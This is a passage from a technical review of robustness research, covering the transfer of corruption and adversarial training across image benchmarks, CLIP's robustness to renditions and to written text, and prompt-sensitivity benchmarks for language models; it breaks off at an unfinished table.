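Yin and colleagues also ran an all-but-one experiment, and their results were far better than those of Geirhos and colleagues. For each of 13 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, they trained a network on the other corruptions at the same severity and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy rose for 12 of the 13:

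| Corruption left out of training | Ordinary training | Training on the other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 54% | 90% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 93% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 85% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 94% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 94% |
| Reduced contrast | 82% | 90% |
| Fog | 90% | 91% |
| Brightness | 95% | 94% |

The large gains are for corruptions that resemble those in the training set. A network tested on shot noise had been trained on speckle and impulse noise, and one tested on Gaussian blur had been trained on several other blurs. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) found that perceptual similarity between training alterations and a test corruption strongly predicts the error on that corruption. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) found that training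 on random noise limited by one norm made classifiers robust, on average, to noise limited by the other norms.

Training on varied transformations seems to help even when none of them closely matches a test corruption. AutoAugment trains a network on images altered by a learned mixture of transformations, which its designers tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations, because the CIFAR-10-C benchmark tests those, and trained a network on the rest. Its average accuracy on the benchmark was 86%, compared with 77% for ordinary training, and it did better on every corruption except pixelation. On reduced contrast, accuracy rose from 82% to 95%, whereas training on noise had made it collapse. But in the wave-pattern test, the network was still less robust than an ordinary one at some frequencies.

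### Attacks of different kinds and strengths

The corruptions so far are random, and the scores are averages. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with adversarial perturbations, where the score is worst-case accuracy, as closely as the attack can estimate it. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five families of perturbation: l∞, l2 and l1 changes, changes to the coefficients of a JPEG-compressed image, and elastic deformations, which warp the picture slightly. Each family had six or seven sizes, each double the previous one, for a total of 32 attacks.

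"Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types" shows that the choice of perturbation sizes can determine whether robustness appears to transfer. When the weaker elastic, JPEG and l1 attacks and the stronger l∞ and l2 attacks are left out, training against the other families seems to give almost no protection against elastic deformation. In the full results, it protects quite well against weak elastic attacks. A study that uses one size per family could therefore find either that robustness transfers or that it doesn't.

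In the opposite direction, training networks against elastic deformation at the three largest of its seven sizes generally raised their accuracy against elastic attacks of those sizes but lowered it against all the other attacks. The researchers had covered a wide range of sizes for every family, so an unlucky choice of size can't explain the result.

A follow-up by the same group, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), measures a similar effect for l∞ training. It scores a network by adding up its accuracy against one attack at six sizes, dividing by the total for the best networks trained against that attack, and multiplying by 100. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as those trained against the attack. The last column averages the scores for six attacks not used in training: l1, elastic, JPEG, and adversarial versions of fog, snow and a striped noise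 called Gabor noise.

| Largest l∞ change in training (pixel values run from 0 to 255) | Accuracy on unaltered images | l∞ score | Average score on six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

As the training perturbations grew to size 4, robustness to both l∞ and the held-out attacks increased. Beyond size 8, the l∞ score kept rising for a while, but the held-out average fell. Someone who tested only with l∞ attacks would have picked size 16 or 32 and lost much of the protection against other attacks. The network trained at size 32 was still more than twice as robust to the held-out attacks as an undefended one.

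Training against l2 changes carried over better, raising the held-out average from 14.0 to 50.7 and improving the score against every attack except fog. Elastic deformation, snow and Gabor noise look nothing like a small l2 change, so robustness did carry over to very different kinds of perturbation. The frequency account would predict the exception for fog. Adding l∞ attacks to the l2 training took twice the computation and raised the average only to 50.9. A large gap remained, since networks trained directly against a given held-out attack scored above 80, and often above 90.

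### Well-tuned noise

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that training on simple noise could improve robustness to other corruptions, contrary to the usual conclusion at the time. They further trained a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. Of the many noise strengths they tried, a standard deviation of about 0.5 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale worked best. Using that strength throughout worked better on non-noise corruptions than drawing from a range of milder ones.

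Another network was trained on speckle noise, which is stronger in the brighter parts of an image and isn't among the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracy on each of those 15, averaged over the five severity levels. The last column gives results for a ResNet-50 that another group trained with ordinary l∞ adversarial training.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Speckle noise | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
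|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 55% | 58% | 21% |
| Shot noise | 27% | 58% | 59% | 19% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 49% | 57% | 12% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 43% | 47% | 21% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 32% | 38% | 31% |
| Motion blur | 39% | 40% | 43% | 30% |
| Zoom blur | 36% | 36% | 42% | 31% |
| Snow | 33% | 34% | 35% | 24% |
| Frost | 38% | 41% | 44% | 26% |
| Fog | 46% | 46% | 44% | 6% |
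| Brightness | 68% | 68% | 68% | 51% |
| Contrast | 39% | 41% | 39% | 8% |
| Elastic distortion | 45% | 47% | 50% | 45% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 49% | 55% | 53% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 58% | 62% | 56% |

Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy by about 31 points on the three noises, 7 on the blurs, 6 on the digital corruptions in the last four rows, and 1 or 2 on weather, which here includes brightness. Accuracy on fog, brightness and contrast did not improve. Average accuracy over the 12 corruptions that aren't noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, and accuracy on clean images barely fell. So robustness carried over to many unseen corruptions, but most of the benefit was on noise.

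Adversarial training did much worse. The resulting network was weaker even on unaltered images, classifying only about 60% of them correctly, which explains part of the drop but can't account for a fall from 46% to 6% on fog. Adversarial training also lowered the accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-152, from 49.1% to 4.6% on fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% on contrast.

Kang and colleagues found that adversarial training helps against elastic deformation and JPEG changes. On ImageNet-C, it slightly lowered ResNet-152's accuracy on both, which Rusak and colleagues see as a conflict. But the tests differ, since ImageNet-C distorts or compresses images without regard to the classifier, while Kang and colleagues searched for the particular distortion that would fool it. A network can become more robust to the worst cases of one type of distortion while its average accuracy on that type falls slightly.

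Rusak and colleagues then trained a classifier alongside a second network that generated noise and kept adjusting it to cause as many errors as possible. One version, which could produce small blotches as well as independent specks, raised accuracy on the non-noise corruptions to 47.0%, about the same as well-tuned Gaussian noise. Combining it with training on pictures repainted in other artistic styles raised accuracy to 50.6%.

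*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* later tested the blotchy-noise network, which was designed to withstand the worst noise, on two corruptions outside ImageNet-C. One replaces the edges of the picture with a plain border, and the other covers a random square. On noise, blur and pixelation, the network had lowered error relative to AlexNet's from 81 to 60. But its error was higher than an ordinary network's on both new corruptions, at 58 compared with 53 on borders and 71 compared with 63 on covered squares.

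### Why the noise experiments disagree

Geirhos and colleagues found almost no transfer from one type of noise to another. But Rusak and colleagues found that training on speckle noise nearly doubled accuracy on Gaussian noise and more than doubled it on impulse noise. Both results can be right, because the experiments differed in more than the choice of noise.

One difference is that the noise used by Geirhos and colleagues reaches higher levels than the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. They cut the contrast of each picture to 30% before adding noise, which makes the noise stronger relative to the picture. At the third-strongest of their eight levels, uniform noise has a standard deviation of about 0.20, equivalent to 0.67 in a picture with full contrast, compared with 0.38 for the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. At such levels, most of the signal is gone, and a network may be able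 to recover the rest only by exploiting exact properties of the noise, for example that every altered pixel is pure black or white. That would explain how a network can outperform people on one type of noise and fail on another, though nobody in these studies tested this directly.

Another difference is that half of Rusak and colleagues' training images had no noise, whereas the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on one noise rarely or never saw undistorted pictures. The starting point also differed, because Rusak and colleagues began with a network that already recognised ImageNet pictures. They got worse results when they trained from scratch with Gaussian noise. Similarly, *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites findings that fine-tuning networks pretrained on large datasets can make them substantially more robust than training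 from scratch.

Training from scratch doesn't rule out transfer, however. The overlapping-score study trained one network from scratch for each ImageNet-C corruption, leaving half of each batch clean. It then measured how much of the benefit of training on one corruption a network could get by training on another. Robustness here is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean images. If training on blur raises robustness to blur by 0.4, and training on noise raises it by 0.2, the ratio is one half. The overlapping score is the average of this ratio and the corresponding ratio for robustness to noise, with negative averages set to zero.

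The three noises had high overlap scores with one another in both network designs tested. Corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped considerably, while borders and covered squares did not overlap with any corruption in ImageNet-C. Networks trained from scratch on both clean and moderately noisy images therefore did transfer robustness from one noise to another. This suggests that Geirhos and colleagues' result is more likely due to the severity of the noise and the lack of clean images, although no experiment here varies these factors separately.

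Yin and colleagues found that noise training greatly reduced accuracy on fog, but Rusak and colleagues found a drop of only two points. Much of this difference may come from how the test images were saved. Rusak and colleagues used the public ImageNet-C files, which are JPEGs, while Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions directly and didn't compress the result. Ford and colleagues compared both versions. In the thickest fog, noise training lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 39.6% on uncompressed images, but only from 42.9% to 40.3% on JPEGs. Compression had already lowered the ordinary network's accuracy, which hid most of the damage from noise training.

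Their noise-trained network also lost most of its robustness to noise when the images were compressed. It classified 57% of images correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% after the same noisy images were saved as JPEGs, a change people can hardly see. Averaged over all severities, noise training improved accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 points without compression and by less than 4 with it. The network had learned to cope with noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and JPEG compression disturbs that independence. Rusak and colleagues' network stayed robust on the compressed files, so noise training does not always produce this weakness.

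### A repetition on a vision transformer

Many current image models use vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the basic experiment on one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026). They fine-tuned separate copies on Gaussian blur and on Gaussian noise at three severities, using 10,000 images per copy.

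Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, and training on even the mildest blur raised it to 72.5%, so robustness carried over between severities of blur. Accuracy on noisy images barely changed with either. Training on noise improved accuracy on noisy images but barely changed it on blurred ones. Neither kind of training noticeably reduced accuracy on clean images.

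This result is milder than those from convolutional networks, where noise training improved accuracy on several blurs and greatly reduced it on fog. The study used only 1,000 test images, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about three percentage points. It could easily have missed gains as small as the four points Rusak and colleagues found for motion blur. It also didn't test fog or contrast, where the frequency account predicts that noise training reduces accuracy.

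Gao and colleagues also examined the networks' internal activity using sparse autoencoders, which break it down into a large set of features, only a few of them active for any one image. The internal similarity between a picture and its blurred copy was almost the same in the fine-tuned network as in the original. It should have increased if training on blur had led the network to use features that blur doesn't affect. The correct answer emerged at an earlier layer after fine-tuning, so the network seems to have learned to classify blurred pictures better without much change in the features it extracts from them. That kind of improvement gives little reason to expect robustness to noise.

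## Testing many image models on shifts they were not trained for

Training experiments can show cause and effect, but each one covers only a few networks. Researchers often compare large numbers of trained models on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 image corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich, who created it, discouraged training on these corruptions but allowed other distortions, such as uniform noise. They argued that because the corruptions are numerous and diverse, a method that improves the score should make networks more robust in general.

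That argument depends on how well the 15 corruptions represent all the others. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that they include no occlusions, translations or rotations. A method can also avoid the test corruptions but still train on images that look almost the same. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie show this in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures made by overlaying altered copies of each photograph, then tested them on motion blur, which none of the networks had been trained on. Networks trained with geometric alterations, such as shifting the copies sideways, did much better than an ordinary network, because overlaid shifted copies look blurred. Networks trained with only colour alterations did no better than the ordinary one.

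### Training images that resemble the test

To study such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues needed a way to measure the distance between a training method and a corruption. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and recorded the activity h(x) of its last hidden layer for each image x. They then described any alteration t by the average change it makes to that activity:

f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

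The minimal sample distance between a training method and a corruption is

minimum over alterations a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

where a runs over 100,000 alterations sampled from the training method, and c over 100 random instances of the corruption. The distance is small if training sometimes produces an alteration that affects the network in much the same way as the corruption does.

The formula uses the closest alteration rather than the average one because networks can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

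To find out whether the distance predicts errors, they trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple operations, five geometric and four affecting colour. For each corruption in CIFAR-10-C, they ranked the combinations by distance and by error. The correlation between the two rankings (1 would be perfect agreement) was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and reached 0.90 for impulse noise. It was weak for pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27). Brightness varies so much between ordinary photographs that the network's features may represent it poorly.

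A further experiment by Mintun and colleagues varied the distance directly. They used AugMix, a training method that randomly combines simple operations and can generate millions of alterations. They sampled 100,000 of these, sorted them by distance from the test corruptions, and trained networks on selected subsets. About 100 of the closest alterations were enough to beat full AugMix training, though only by about one percentage point. Training on the most distant alterations lowered accuracy by about five points. Resemblance to the test corruptions therefore causes some of the improvement, and a few similar alterations provide most of the benefit.

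### Ten corruptions unlike the first fifteen

If a method's gains come from resemblance to ImageNet-C, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions, noises and patterns that hide part of the picture, all mild enough for a person to recognise the image. They generated 100,000 candidate sets of ten from these corruptions. They kept an ordinary network's average error within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C, since a harder set would have made every method look worse.

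They then measured how far each new corruption was from its nearest counterpart in ImageNet-C and chose the ten that contributed most to the distance. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"), includes checkerboards, concentric waves and sparkles. Mintun and colleagues fixed the selection procedure before looking at any training method's scores, so they didn't choose corruptions to make particular methods score badly.

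The table compares seven methods with ordinary training, all on ResNet-50 networks. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the picture. DeepAugment distorts photographs in varied ways by passing them through another network whose internal workings it randomly disturbs. Learned noise is the blotchy noise that Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to generate. The last column is the gain on the new corruptions divided by the gain on ImageNet-C.

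| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on new corruptions (points) | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Repainted pictures | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
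| Learned noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Every method kept some of its gain, but the share varied from about an eighth to nearly two thirds. Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, yet AugMix is more than four points better on the new corruptions. Methods that use many kinds of alteration generally kept more of their gain than those that use only noise. The figures in the last three rows are less exact because they come from networks that other groups trained with different settings.

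An ordinary ResNet-50 does about equally well on the old and new corruptions, but the new ones could still be harder for good networks in general. To check this, Mintun and colleagues tested five strong models that don't rely mainly on altered training images. Three had error rates 2.3 to 3.4 points lower on the new corruptions than on the old ones, one did about the same on both, and one had an error rate 1.1 points higher on the new ones. The seven methods therefore probably did worse on the new corruptions because those corruptions differ from their training images.

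Even the remaining gains depend heavily on a few corruptions. All seven methods improved on blue sample noise, which is similar in concept to the impulse noise in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues suspect that their measure overestimated its distance from ImageNet-C. Without blue sample noise and the checkerboard corruption, the error is 57.4% for ordinary training, 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, so the gains from AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian almost disappear. AugMix keeps a gain of about three percentage points.

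Some methods also increased the error on certain shifts. Learned noise raised it on checkerboards from 49.4% to 56.9%. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian raised the error on chromatic aberration (the coloured fringes that a cheap lens produces) from 42.9% to 59.5%.

Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting types of corruption into separate groups for training, tuning and final testing, as researchers already do with images. By that standard, the 15 main corruption types in ImageNet-C are a very small dataset. The benchmark also includes a few extra corruptions for tuning, but they resemble the other 15 too closely to serve as a held-out test.

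### From altered photographs to new ones

ImageNet-C and its counterpart both use a program to alter existing photographs. In practice, images more often differ because they come from another place, camera or time. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions to find out whether robustness to synthetic changes carries over to natural shifts, where the test images are unmodified. The natural test sets included ImageNetV2 (new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure), ObjectNet (objects in a variety of scenes) and neighbouring frames from videos.

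Better models tend to be more accurate on everything, which makes robustness hard to measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich had already found that newer networks made fewer errors than AlexNet on ImageNet-C mostly because they made fewer errors on clean images. Corruption reduced their accuracy by about as much as it reduced AlexNet's.

Taori and colleagues therefore compared each model with others of the same standard accuracy. They took 78 models trained without any special method for robustness and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the standard one. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below that line:

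ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the shifted-test accuracy that the line predicts. Suppose model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If the line predicts 70% for A and 81% for B, A's effective robustness is +5 points and B's is −5, although B is slightly more accurate on the shifted test.

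A method can also improve effective robustness by lowering a model's accuracy on ordinary images. Taori and colleagues therefore define relative robustness as the change the method makes to a given model's accuracy on shifted images. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

On ImageNetV2, the line fits the ordinary models almost perfectly, and most methods for improving robustness left models close to it. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Results on the other natural shifts were similar.

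The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but the benefit was small and inconsistent. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. Another, trained on 300 million images collected by Google, had −0.2. The number of images alone doesn't seem to determine effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random samples of ImageNet, as small as one thirty-second of the full set, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not.

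Adversarial training helped on one natural shift that resembles a small perturbation. Taori and colleagues scored models on the worst of several neighbouring video frames that a person would find nearly identical. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. However, adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate on these frames than ordinary ones, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points, because their steadier predictions did not make up for their lower starting accuracy.

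### Renditions, blurry pictures and French shopfronts

At about the same time, another group found that synthetic training does help with natural shifts (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020, *The Many Faces of Robustness*). They collected 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings, toys, tattoos and embroidery, which the original ImageNet had deliberately excluded. The table gives error rates on this test set, called ImageNet-R, and on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

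| Network | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| With ten times more labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| With speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| With l∞ adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| With repainted pictures | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| With AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| With DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
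| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8% | 58.7% |

The varied alterations helped most, while simple noise and extra photographs barely helped. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 blurry pictures from Flickr and found that methods which improved accuracy on ImageNet-C's artificial blurs improved it on these pictures too.

The same methods did little to help networks cope with a change of country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from photographs of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and tested them on shopfronts in France. Error rates roughly doubled whichever way the researchers altered the training images. French buildings and shop designs look different, and adding noise or changing colours in the training images doesn't show a network those designs. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that no method they tested improved robustness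 consistently.

The two studies' findings differ less than their summaries suggest. When Taori and colleagues applied their own measure to ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, while some models trained on extra data reached as much as 29.1. Both groups found that training on synthetically altered images helps with renditions, and the remaining difference comes mostly from which natural shifts they tested.

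Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness to an artificial alteration carries over to a real-world change if a network represents the two similarly. This fits the results fairly well. Artificial blur resembles real blur, and DeepAugment changes textures, as painting and embroidery do. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs with no visible distortion that training on altered images could counteract. But Mintun and colleagues didn't test the idea on natural images, and their distance measure describes low-level changes such as noise and warping, so it isn't clear that it could measure the difference between photographs of shops in two countries.

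### Training on images from the web

The largest gains on renditions have come from models that learn from pictures and captions gathered from the web. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned to match 400 million images with their captions. It classifies a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best, without training on that classification task.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with standard ImageNet models of the same design. One CLIP model, a ViT-B/16, was about 16 points less accurate than its counterpart on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but it scored 77.8% against 50.9% on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-C it scored 43.9% against 60.1%, about the same deficit as on ordinary photographs. CLIP's training had greatly improved robustness to changes of style but had not noticeably improved robustness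 to corruptions.

CLIP can also be misled by words written on a picture, a weakness that ordinary classifiers barely share. Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class in eight places on each picture. The standard ViT-B/16 answered with the written class for 0.02% of pictures and still had 80.1% accuracy. CLIP did so for 25.1% of pictures, and its accuracy fell to 45.6%. It responded to the words because it had learned to connect images with language.

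CLIP may do well on renditions because varied training produces general robustness, or because the web is full of drawings and renditions weren't new to it. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second explanation by removing lookalikes from the training data. They began with about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, and added ImageNet's training photographs. For every test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch. By this measure, the sketches were then as unfamiliar to a model trained on the resulting data as to one trained on ImageNet.

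This removed 8.3 million images, and a CLIP model trained on the rest was 44.8% accurate on the sketches, down from 50.2%. Based on the trend across ImageNet-trained models, the researchers would have expected a model with the same accuracy on photographs to score about 14%. They concluded that close matches to the test images could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

They acknowledged that many drawings remained. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats. A year later, largely the same group labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They found that at least 6.4% of the earlier, pruned dataset, or more than ten million images, were renditions.

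They then assembled 57 million images that were almost all photographs and trained CLIP on those alone. For comparison, they trained it on two other sets of the same size. The accuracies below are averages over several test sets, from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
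| 13 million photographs replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP models trained without renditions lost more than half their accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million. This gave no sign that more photographs would close the gap, but nobody has run the experiment with billions of them.

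The 2024 result overturns the interpretation of the 2023 result more than its data. CLIP can recognise sketches of dogs without having seen any in training, but it does seem to need sketches of other things. Robustness therefore carries over far better from one object to another within a style than from photographs to a style absent from training. Photographs still helped somewhat, since models that had seen more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. As in the experiments with impulse noise, a modest share of relevant examples was enough. Renditions made up only an estimated 8–14% of the random sample, though it also contained many images that the classifiers could not clearly assign to either group.

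### Current vision-language models

Models trained on web data are still unevenly robust. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on photographs labelled by what makes them unusual. At a given overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better on six of ten factors, including unusual colours, textures and sizes, but worse when the object had an unusual pose or was only partly visible.

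The source of the training images affected this pattern more than their number did. CLIP models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes than those trained on OpenAI's collection, but less robust to unusual poses and backgrounds. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trend.

Newer vision-language models can answer questions about a picture in prose. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes them as fairly robust to many common corruptions, but less so to noise, motion blur, defocus blur and snow. They presumably handle the others well because those are common in their training data. This explanation would fit the CLIP experiments, but nobody has tested it by retraining one of these models without corrupted images.

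*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested 11 models from four families (Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma) under 133 settings: 42 corruptions at three severities each, plus seven alterations that are either on or off. The families had different weaknesses, and parameter count did not determine robustness. Because the families differ in their training data, their design and the way they connect images to text, the comparison can't show which of these causes the differences. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) also groups its tests by corruption family, following ImageNet-C, which makes such differences easier to see than a single average would.

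### Correlation and cause

Comparing finished models can mislead about what causes robustness. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on a few individual corruptions, such as brightness changes and Gaussian blur, predicted performance on natural dataset shifts better than accuracy on most others. Yet models trained on brightness changes or Gaussian blur showed no substantial effective robustness on the natural shifts, so something else must have made certain models good at both the corruptions and the shifts.

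A weak correlation doesn't rule out transfer either. An average over dozens of corruptions can hide a connection between one of them and one natural shift, such as the one between artificial and real blur. Taori and colleagues say their results leave room for such connections. The correlation also depends on which published models researchers happened to build. If only three or four of the 204 use a particular method, that method will hardly affect the correlation, however well it works.

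Retraining a model without certain images can show that they matter less than a correlation suggests. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted the LAION images that closely matched test sketches and retrained CLIP, its accuracy on sketches fell by only 5.4 points. Before the deletion, CLIP had correctly classified 35% of the test sketches with no close match in LAION and 69% of those with a near-exact copy. Sketches with many lookalikes online may mostly show common objects drawn in conventional ways, which would be easier to recognise even without the matches.

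## Prompt sensitivity in language models, family by family

A prompt is the text someone gives a language model. A model is prompt-sensitive when its answers change with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. Early studies each tested one family of perturbations, such as changes of layout. More recent studies apply several families to the same questions, so researchers can see whether a model that withstands one family also withstands another. These questions have known answers, unlike those in tests of moral verdicts.

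### One family at a time

In 2024 Sclar and colleagues published FormatSpread, which varies only a prompt's layout (capitalization, spacing and separators) and measures the gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts. The gap reached 76 percentage points on one task, according to *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

Mizrahi and colleagues, also in 2024, varied the wording instead. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), they tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test instances, and found that paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking. They called for multi-prompt evaluation, which scores a model on many wordings of a task instead of one. Another 2024 study that the same paper describes found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, whose scores varied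 slightly more between prompts than those of the 7B version. (The number followed by B is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

Su and colleagues tested an even smaller change, the choice of separator between the solved examples that prompts often include before the real question. They tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. Choosing the right separator could make any of the three look the best. Telling the model which separator to expect helped, raising Qwen's accuracy by 14.2 points.

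GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?", a gap of 45.6 points. But its mean accuracy over the 30 separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the worst result is about four standard deviations below the mean. The gap therefore reflects very low accuracy on one or two separators more than it reflects typical performance.

None of these results shows whether a model that is robust to paraphrasing is also robust to unusual layouts. That would require testing the same models on the same questions with both kinds of change.

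### Four families on the same questions

Romanou and colleagues did this in Brittlebench, which they revised in October 2026. They applied 15 perturbations to six multiple-choice tests and ran eight models on every version. Two were commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and the other six were open-weight models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 series. The perturbations fall into four families:

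- Word-level edits are typos, deleted function words, merged words, split words, and extra spaces, either around punctuation or scattered through the text.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Prompt augmentation adds text, such as a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing rewords the question by changing its vocabulary, its syntax or anything the paraphraser likes. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases.

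The default severities differ widely. The typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of being altered, a much higher rate than in ordinary careless typing, while padding leaves the question unchanged.

Failures were rare in the meaning check described earlier. One example was a word-level edit that broke up the phrase "greater than". Three people independently rated the paraphrases on a five-point scale, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5.

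Accuracy alone can't separate a hard test from a model that is easily thrown off, so Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the results into two parts. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a given version of a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Var(Y) = variance between questions of their average Y + average over questions of the variance of Y between versions

The first term measures item difficulty and the second measures the prompt effect. A model's brittleness score is the second term's share of the total. Suppose a test has three questions, and a model gets one right in every version, one wrong in every version and one right in half the versions. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.167 comes from differences between questions and 0.083 from the wording of the third, so the brittleness score is one third.

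The prompt effect accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. It also accounted for over half of the variance on two tests, MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues think this is because many models now know the material about equally well, so they differ mainly in robustness. That seems plausible for MMLU. But GPQA's science questions are very difficult, and a model that is guessing will also change its answers whenever the prompt changes, so the score doesn't show whether a model is guessing or knows the material but is sensitive to the prompt.

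### Eight profiles

The table gives each model's loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the six tests, with no solved examples in the prompt. Each figure is for the most damaging perturbation in the family.

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
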